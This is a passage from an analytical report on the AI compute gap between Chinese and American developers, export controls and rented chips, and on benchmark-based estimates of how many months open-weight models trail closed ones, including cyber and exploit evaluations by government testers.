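No developer works like this, because its chips are of several types, sit in several places and are also needed for other work. Suppose that half of DeepSeek's capacity serves users and that final training runs get 12.3% of the rest, the same share as at Z.ai. The same run would then take about ten weeks, and DeepSeek could complete five a year. V4-Pro and V4-Flash together took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly one such run. If the estimate of 35,000 is right, DeepSeek would therefore have plenty of compute left for reinforcement learning and unreleased models, but the estimate could also be too high.

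Final training runs are thus not the tightest limit on a company of this size. Experiments and customers compete for the same chips, and in 2026 customer demand helped push up prices. Z.ai's results announcement describes a shortage of computing power since February 2026 and an 83% rise in its API prices from the end of 2025. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reported that MiniMax had also raised prices, and linked both companies' increases to strong demand and limited capacity.

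### Where Chinese developers get their compute

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers can still buy permitted or Chinese-made chips, rent restricted chips abroad, or obtain smuggled ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates, in H100-equivalents, how much compute the country as a whole has from each source. The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, and Nvidia's later B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 of them in 16-bit arithmetic.

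| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

China's total compute equals about 1.1 million B300-equivalents. The five Chinese developers that Pilz and Khan cover would together hold 650,000, which is plausible because the national total also includes smaller companies, universities and the state.

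Figures for legal imports are the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. After the first export controls, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China. They matched its leading chips in arithmetic and differed mainly in exchanging data with one another more slowly. The US government restricted both in October 2023, and Nvidia then sold the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before another restriction in April 2025, but these add only 224,000 H100-equivalents to the total. That number understates their value to a company that serves many users, because the H20 reads its memory very quickly, which matters more than arithmetic when a model is generating text. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference.

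Some developers also stocked up on chips before export controls existed. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, went from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019. High-Flyer then spent heavily on two data centres. The reported cost of about $180 million may cover one or both. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips at the time.

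Chinese customers can now buy the H200 under licence, reportedly up to 75,000 chips each, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). A customer that received the full amount would gain about 30,000 B300-equivalents, nearly as much compute as Pilz and Khan attribute to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk left orders under these licences out of its count because nobody had confirmed them.

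ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure of 140,000 smuggled chips from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that gave a range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation based on reported cases and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The median had been 240,000 until news emerged of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Because one news story raised the estimate by 30%, it is too uncertain to support fine comparisons. Nvidia also doesn't help owners of smuggled chips when something breaks, which may make large clusters hard to maintain.

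Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of Chinese-made AI chips, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu for much of the rest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's expected output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps a chip supplied with data. China makes little of it, so Huawei has relied on foreign stock bought before the export controls or obtained through smuggling. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

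Estimates of Huawei's 2026 production vary. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP range of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, while Epoch AI's figure converts to at least 250,000. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI later arrived at the same number as its central estimate, so forecasters have underestimated Huawei's volume before. CFR still put Huawei's 2025 output at only 5% of Nvidia's, because the higher volume does little to offset the weakness of each chip.

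Software also limits these chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Developers complained that Huawei's software crashed and was poorly documented, and several companies planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. That division may be changing. Z.ai says its GLM models now run about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best foreign ones, but this claim is about inference, not training. Yan said in August that MiniMax would soon bring a large cluster of Chinese chips online.

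Remote access, in which Chinese companies rent chips they are not allowed to import, is the largest category of compute and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk built its estimate from known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. King set bounds instead. She began with the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, then removed those belonging to firms without cloud businesses, those sold to China and those reserved for American AI labs. About 9 million remained, which is the most that Chinese companies could be renting. Deals reported in the press add up to 670,000, and King thinks the true number is probably close to that.

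ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That delay seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the engineers can work from another continent. One reader of the article suggested that China's limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

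ChinaTalk also checked its supply-side total by estimating how much work China's chips do. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* puts the country's inference at 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, or 431,000 if busy servers average 55% utilisation. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. The author then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, which gives 2.8 million, the same as the supply-side total.

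The match is limited evidence because it depends on the assumed percentage. An assumption of 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million. The training figure is more informative. It is based on DeepSeek's disclosure that V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, increased by half in case of under-reporting and scaled up to the whole country. The resulting 128,000 H100-equivalents equal about 51,000 B300-equivalents, less than half of what Pilz and Khan project for the average top-five Chinese developer. If both estimates are roughly right, training uses a small part of China's compute.

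### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026 the United States did not limit how much compute a Chinese company could rent abroad. A Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

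The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That implies a current interval of about six months, which matches the gaps between Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3. The worked example for DeepSeek suggests why releases would slow. A company that loses part of its compute can still find a few weeks of chip time for a final training run, but it has to cut back on earlier experiments or on the capacity it sells to customers.

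Moonshot's forecast concerns a complete loss of access, and nobody yet knows how many licences the department will grant or how well it can identify the real customer behind a rental contract. Other estimates of the damage are also provisional. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, estimated a possible delay of up to nine months and attributed it to several pressures, including export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

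The rule probably affects start-ups more than Alibaba or Huawei. MiniMax rents all its R&D compute, and Z.ai lists its dependence on outside suppliers among its principal risks. Neither company's figures show how much of that compute is abroad, so their exposure could be anything from slight to severe.

### Open-weight developers with more chips or money

Amazon, Google and Meta publish the weights of some of their models and face none of these restrictions. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, or about $160 billion each on average. Alibaba, the best-funded of the main Chinese open-weight developers, has planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year.

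OpenAI, which released the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, more than ten times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent in the periods they disclosed. Nvidia could use the chips it designs for its own Nemotron models, but it sells nearly all of them, so its chip production doesn't show how much compute it uses.

These companies can choose how much compute to put into an open model. Meta could carry out a far larger training run than the one behind Muse Spark Open, and OpenAI probably used far more training compute for GPT-5 than for gpt-oss-120b. A start-up such as Moonshot has less choice. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan said that start-ups feel the compute shortage at Chinese labs most. He attributed the shortage to export controls and a lack of capital, so relaxing the controls would remove only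 one of the causes.

Because Mistral is a French company, it can buy the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers cannot. It sells computing capacity through its cloud service, Mistral Compute, but that business is far smaller than Amazon's or Google's, so Mistral depends more than they do on investors to pay for chips.

### Has the gap widened since 2023?

No one has published a consistent yearly count of compute by developer, and estimates for 2026 alone differ by a factor of three.

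| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| King | Compute owned in the United States and in China | More than 20 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | Average access of the top five developers in each country | 10 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | National capacity | About 7 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk | The rest of the world's chips and those China owns or rents | About 6 to 1 |

The figure of seven comes from Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency. Much of the disagreement concerns rented chips. King's ratio excludes them, while ChinaTalk counts them as Chinese, and they make up over a third of its total. Comparing an early estimate of one kind with a later estimate of the other would create a false trend.

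Production figures are better evidence of the trend. CFR projected that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even as the number of Huawei chips rose fivefold. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 agrees with CFR's. The chips that Chinese companies can legally import have also fallen further behind Nvidia's best. In 2023 they could buy the H800, which matched Nvidia's best chip in arithmetic power, but the H200s now available under licence are well behind the B300.

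Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about as large as all the AI compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. The two estimates convert chips somewhat differently, but the world's stock will probably grow by more than half in 2026. To keep its share of that stock, China would need to add at least 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Huawei might supply 880,000. The rest would have to come from smaller Chinese chipmakers, licensed H200s, smuggling and rental, which the United States has just restricted. The gap between the United States and China has therefore probably widened, though Chinese developers have far more compute than they did in 2023. Z.ai's R&D budget in 2025 was six times its 2023 level.

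The gap between open-weight and closed developers has not necessarily changed in the same way. Meta was the richest company publishing large open models in 2023, and by the end of 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI had also begun publishing them.

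## Benchmark measurements of the gap between open and closed models

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Analysts base these estimates on scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates vary because analysts count the time differently and choose different benchmarks. Open-weight models come closest on well-known public benchmarks and tend to trail further on benchmarks whose questions their developers have probably not seen.

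### Ways of counting the lag

Suppose the best closed and open models had the following scores on some test, and that today is 1 March.

| Date | Best closed score | Best open score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 50 | 45 |
| 1 June | 60 | 45 |
| 1 September | 70 | 45 |
| 1 December | 70 | 62 |
| 1 March (today) | 70 | 62 |

The lag at release runs from the day a closed model first matched or beat the open model's score to the day the open model came out. A closed model first reached at least 62 on 1 September, so the lag at release is three months. The lag today runs from the same day to the current date, so it is six months and grows until someone releases a better open model.

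The backward-looking gap is measured by score thresholds instead of by models. An analyst sets thresholds at intervals, such as every five points, and measures how long open models took to cross each one after a closed model had. On 1 December the open model crossed 50, 55 and 60 together. One closed model had crossed 50 eleven months earlier, and another had crossed both 55 and 60 six months earlier. If each pair of models counts once, the average gap is 8.5 months.

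The same history therefore gives a lag of three, six or 8.5 months. The lag at release is also sensitive to small differences in score. If the open model had scored 60 instead of 62, its lag at release would have been six months, because the June model had already scored 60. Some analysts avoid such jumps by fitting a trend line to the closed models' scores. A straight line between the June and September scores reaches 62 around 19 June, which gives a lag of about 5.5 months.

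All these methods use past results, so they do not measure how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. In the example, the wait for an open model with a score of 70 will be longer than six months, but on 1 March no one knows how much longer.

Analysts must also decide when an open model counts as released, because developers often sell access before they publish the weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Measured from the launch, the model's lag is 12 days shorter than if measured from the promised weights date.

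### The position in December 2026

Raschka counts from the day the weights came out and uses the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | |
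| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | 177 days |

The lag did not rise or fall steadily across these five releases. K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag at release, but Llama 3.1 405B, released more than two years earlier, had a lag no more than a week longer.

On 3 December the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best open-weight model, the Chinese K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best open-weight model from an American company, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Ergo was therefore about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

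A model's place also depends on which closed developer it is compared with. Artificial Analysis publishes a separate Intelligence Index, which combines ten current tests of office work, coding, science and factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model in fourth place with 55 points. At launch, K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this index, Franzen reported, even though it trailed Anthropic's best model by two months or more on the other index.

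### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can track progress for only a limited time, because nearly all models fail it at first and get close to full marks a few years later. Epoch AI created the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine many benchmarks into one longer scale. The ECI assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

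Epoch AI scores models on a scale with arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. In October 2025 it found that the leading open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January.

The increase is too small to establish that the gap was widening. Epoch AI revises old scores as new results arrive, sometimes by more than one point. It gave OpenAI's o3 144 points in the October table and 147 in the May table, so the distance between o3 and GPT-5 fell from about six points to three although neither model had changed. Individual scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model that spring, scored 151.6, with a range from 148 to 159, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range from 155 to 166.

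Epoch AI's averages are also not directly comparable with Raschka's day counts. Raschka's rule gives longer lags when applied to the May scores. Kimi K2.5, with 148.2 points, came out 173 days after GPT-5, which had 150. K2.6 came out 153 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had 153.5. Both lags are at least five months, so Epoch AI presumably matches open and closed models in some other way.

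### Public and private tests

A 2026 analysis covered nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download, and eight private ones, whose owners withhold the questions. It found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. It used the backward-looking gap, with about 110 threshold crossings. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open models makes almost no difference to the results after July 2024.

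The backward-looking method may explain why these figures are higher than Epoch AI's, but it cannot explain the difference between public and private tests, because the analysis used the same method for both.

Training towards known tests is a likely cause. Public questions can end up in a model's training text, and developers who leave them out can still train on thousands of tasks that closely resemble them. That raises the model's score more than its ability at other work. Closed developers can do the same, but the 17-benchmark analysis suggests that large closed companies may concentrate less on benchmark scores because they have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

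There are other possible causes. Owners of private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty installation by the host can lower a model's score. Closed models may also have looked further ahead than they were on some private tests. For example, OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented chips. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check the installation. CAISI (2026) then estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

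CAISI's estimate comes from a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. Each AI model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI fitted a capability scale to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas. Every 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

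The results on individual tests show where the gap comes from.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
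| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The two software tests make the best comparison because they cover similar skills. V4 Pro was 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public one and 34 behind on the private one. Training towards SWE-Bench would produce this pattern. However, V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the gaps. Scores on GPQA are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for any model to pull ahead, while scores on the three tests with large gaps are far from it.

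CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, whereas a developer can choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks may therefore explain part of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and that its overall capability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In November 2025, CAISI had tested Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American ones.

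CAISI's trend lines compare American models with Chinese ones. For V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, they also compare open models with closed ones, because those two models are open-weight and the American models ahead of them are closed. The comparison would not cover an American open-weight model such as Ergo.

### Cyber capability and visual reasoning

Government testers have studied hacking ability more closely than any other skill. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled code does, and on simulated company networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

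UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on short cyber tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on test networks. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones. UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few networks and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber capability at the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which also implies a lag of about four months.

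The next GLM model, GLM-5.3, did not clearly shorten the gap. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a version of the ECI for cyber tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April, and UK AISI had warned that its own figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match those two models.

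Anthropic measured the gap by one ability, whether a model can build complete software exploits by itself. In September, five months after announcing that Mythos Preview could, it reported that GLM-5.3 could too (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours caution about releasing such models, but its five-month figure is slightly lower than Barry's. Building exploits at all is a lower bar than building them as reliably as Mythos Preview does.

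There are fewer measurements of the gap in subjects other than cyber security. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. The test has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so a few different answers could noticeably change the estimated lag.

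### Catching up in each era

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, covers a longer history and mostly uses tests that the firm ran itself. It divides the period since 2022 into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each, because a test that distinguished between the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026. It sets the best score on each benchmark to 100 and averages the results.

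In the first era, Llama 2 scored 40 against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B. The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, which an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched after 8.5 months. In the current, agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The GLM-5.2 result agrees with CAISI's, which came from a largely different set of tests.

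Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The 4.8 months for Opus 4.5 fits this pattern well, but the six months for GPT-5.2 fits it less well. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend, especially when the analysts decide where each era begins. The figures measure the time to match the first strong model of an era, and closed developers have usually released better ones by then.

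### Five results for Kimi K3

Many groups measured Kimi K3 within weeks of its launch in July 2026, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 also beat Claude Fable 5 on their agent benchmarks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi was less favourable, judging the model to be at least four months behind and most likely six. An unofficial ECI score supported this estimate.

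The lowest placing came from a joint government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 real flaws in the code that runs web pages in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the top American models. The leading models gained full control of the target program on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same test.

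| Measure | Kimi K3's position |
|---|---|
| Votes on front-end coding, Arena | First, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Four agent benchmarks, Cloutier and colleagues | Ahead of Claude Fable 5, which was 48 days old when K3's weights came out |
| Progress Index, Raschka | 95 days behind |
| ECI, unofficial score reported by thezvi | About six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, UK AISI and CAISI | 32% against 76% |

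Arena voters mostly favor answers that look good on a quick inspection, and web-page design suits that kind of judgement. The exploit test requires many correct steps in a row and gives no credit for presentation. K3 may well have been level with the best closed models at web-page design and many months behind them on exploits, but the exploit result is preliminary and covers one narrow skill. The Progress Index and the ECI are better guides to general capability because they average over many tests, and they put K3 three to six months behind.

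### Unreleased models, real work and the pace of progress

The lag between published models understates how far ahead closed developers are internally, because they finish models well before releasing them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also consider a case in which Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5's release, which in this case would be about 289 days after Anthropic finished Mythos. Open-weight developers also delay releasing finished models, so the true gap between the companies is smaller, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

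Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of reliability in everyday work. Staff at SemiAnalysis still prefer Fable 5 to K3 for their own tasks, even though K3 scored higher on their tests. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the limits of benchmarks. A high score can also require more computing. thezvi points out that Moonshot AI ran its published K3 tests at the maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. Users who limit time or spending may get worse results than the score suggests.

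A month of lag represents a larger gap in capability when the best closed models are improving faster. The best closed model gained about 1.1 ECI points a month between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, which implies about 2.2 points a month since April. Both rates are approximate because the index has been revised. If they are roughly right, a three-month lag in late 2026 covers about as many points as a six-month lag did the previous winter, and open-weight developers could have halved their lag without narrowing the gap in capability.

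## Studies of how developers with less compute keep up

Leading Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute of leading American ones, yet most estimates put the best open-weight models only three to eight months behind the best closed ones. The compute figure compares countries, so it only roughly describes the difference between open and closed developers, but the lag still looks short given how large that difference is. Distillation, or training on stronger models' outputs, is probably the largest single reason, though the evidence is thin. How surprising the short lag is also depends on how fast the best models are improving.

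### Converting a compute gap into months

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. A developer that doubles its compute, and also halves the compute it needs for a given result, has four times as much effective compute as before. If effective compute grows *g*-fold a year, a gap of *G* to one is worth

months = 12 × ln *G* ÷ ln *g*

If growth is 15-fold a year, a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 10.2 months. A lag of four months corresponds to a gap of only 15^(4/12), or about 2.5 to one, so something else would have to account for the remaining factor of four in a tenfold gap.

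The 15-fold rate is an assumption, but Moonshot AI's models allow a rough check. Kimi K3 came out a year after K2 and probably took 3.2 to 7 times as much training compute. The company also claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. Together, these imply growth of 8- to 17-fold a year, so a tenfold gap corresponds to 10 to 13 months. This range assumes that the efficiency claim is right, that K3 was trained on 15.5 to 33 trillion tokens, and that the whole frontier advanced as fast as this one company.

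| Growth in effective compute per year | What a tenfold gap is worth | Factor left to explain if the lag is four months | Factor left to explain if the lag is eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 17 months | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 8-fold | 13 months | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 15-fold | 10 months | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 30-fold | 8 months | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The choice of lag matters as much as the growth rate. With 15-fold growth and the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the unexplained factor is 1.6, well within the error of the compute estimates.

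The conversion also assumes that a tenfold gap in chips means a tenfold gap in compute for developing models. In a July post on K3, Lambert points out that Chinese developers have had fewer users to serve, so they could use a larger share of their compute for training. If an American company put 40% of its compute into developing models and a Chinese company put in 80%, a tenfold gap in chips would be a fivefold gap in R&D compute. The unexplained factor would then be two instead of four. This advantage may be shrinking, since Moonshot AI lacked the capacity to keep accepting new subscriptions after K3's launch and had to pause them.

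For some start-ups the gap is much wider than tenfold. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay considers three ways such companies might do more with less compute: inventing better methods, copying other people's, and distilling stronger models. A tenfold gap stays tenfold if every company halves its training costs, so each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

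### Inventing better methods

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer with less compute but good ideas. It devised multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record that a model keeps of earlier tokens, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades several attempts at the same problem against one another and so doesn't need a second model to judge them. A shortage of chips may encourage this kind of work. A risky design that fails also wastes less compute in a small training run, so companies with huge runs have more reason to stick with what they know.

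Epoch AI suspects that richer companies have an advantage in inventing new methods. Testing whether a method still works in larger models takes a lot of compute. Some methods, including the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models), also save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. Richer companies can also outbid others for researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

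Past advances support the same conclusion, since Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, though this evidence is weaker if those ideas didn't require much compute to find, which is possible. Lambert thinks Chinese developers get far more from each dollar, perhaps partly because they pay researchers less. But lower salaries save money without making training runs more efficient.

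### Kimi K3's 2.5-fold gain

Moonshot AI claims that K3 reaches the same validation loss as K2 with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Validation loss is a model's average error when it predicts the next token in text that its developer kept out of training.

The gain comes from several changes. In standard attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Three-quarters of K3's attention layers instead use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. Another change, Attention Residuals, lets a layer directly use the outputs of much earlier layers. K3 also compresses each token's representation before sending it to the experts, which makes it practical to have 896 of them. Moonshot AI also retuned the training settings for the new design and changed the data.

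Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes most of the new components as more efficient versions of existing ones, with Attention Residuals as the exception. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that Attention Residuals alone matched a standard model while using 20% less training compute, a 1.25-fold gain. If the gains multiply, the other changes together would have to contribute a factor of two to reach a 2.5-fold total.

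To check the claim, an outside group could use each design to train small models of several sizes on the same text. It would fit a curve of loss against compute for each design and test whether the curves predict the loss of a larger model left out of the fit. The horizontal distance between the curves would then show how much compute the new design saves. This test would cover the architecture and training settings. It couldn't cover the contribution of better data, because Moonshot AI published K3's weights and code but not its training data.

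*Complex KDA* (2026) describes a test of this kind on KDA, a modified KDA and an ordinary Transformer. The fitted curves predicted the held-out models at the largest scale with low error. However, the estimates shifted when the researchers took the irreducible loss, the error that no amount of compute can remove, from another study. They warn that larger experiments could still change the fit noticeably.

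They also found that, in small models, the advantage of KDA and similar designs over the Transformer shrank when training continued far past the compute-optimal number of tokens. The fitted curves did not clearly show the same decline. If it does occur in large models, short tests could overstate the saving for K3, because Moonshot AI trained K2 on about 480 tokens per active parameter and may have trained K3 for similarly long.

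Even an accurate figure of 2.5 would not show that Moonshot AI had narrowed the gap with closed developers. At 15-fold annual growth, a 2.5-fold improvement is worth about four months, but only if closed developers made no efficiency gains that year. They almost certainly made some, but they don't publish the numbers. Validation loss also measures only next-token prediction, not improvements in the later stages of training, where a model learns to use tools and complete long tasks.

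### Copying other developers' methods

A developer that copies a method doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments that led to it. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a company will put more people on a problem once a rival has solved it. Lambert thinks this is a large part of why Chinese developers get so much from their money, since American companies spend heavily on finding the next big step and following them costs less.

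Good teams can replicate a system from little information about it. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the broad outlines of its design. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much compute.

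Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI gave few details of o1, but several other developers had reasoning models within months. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Rich companies also copy. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic re-created reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

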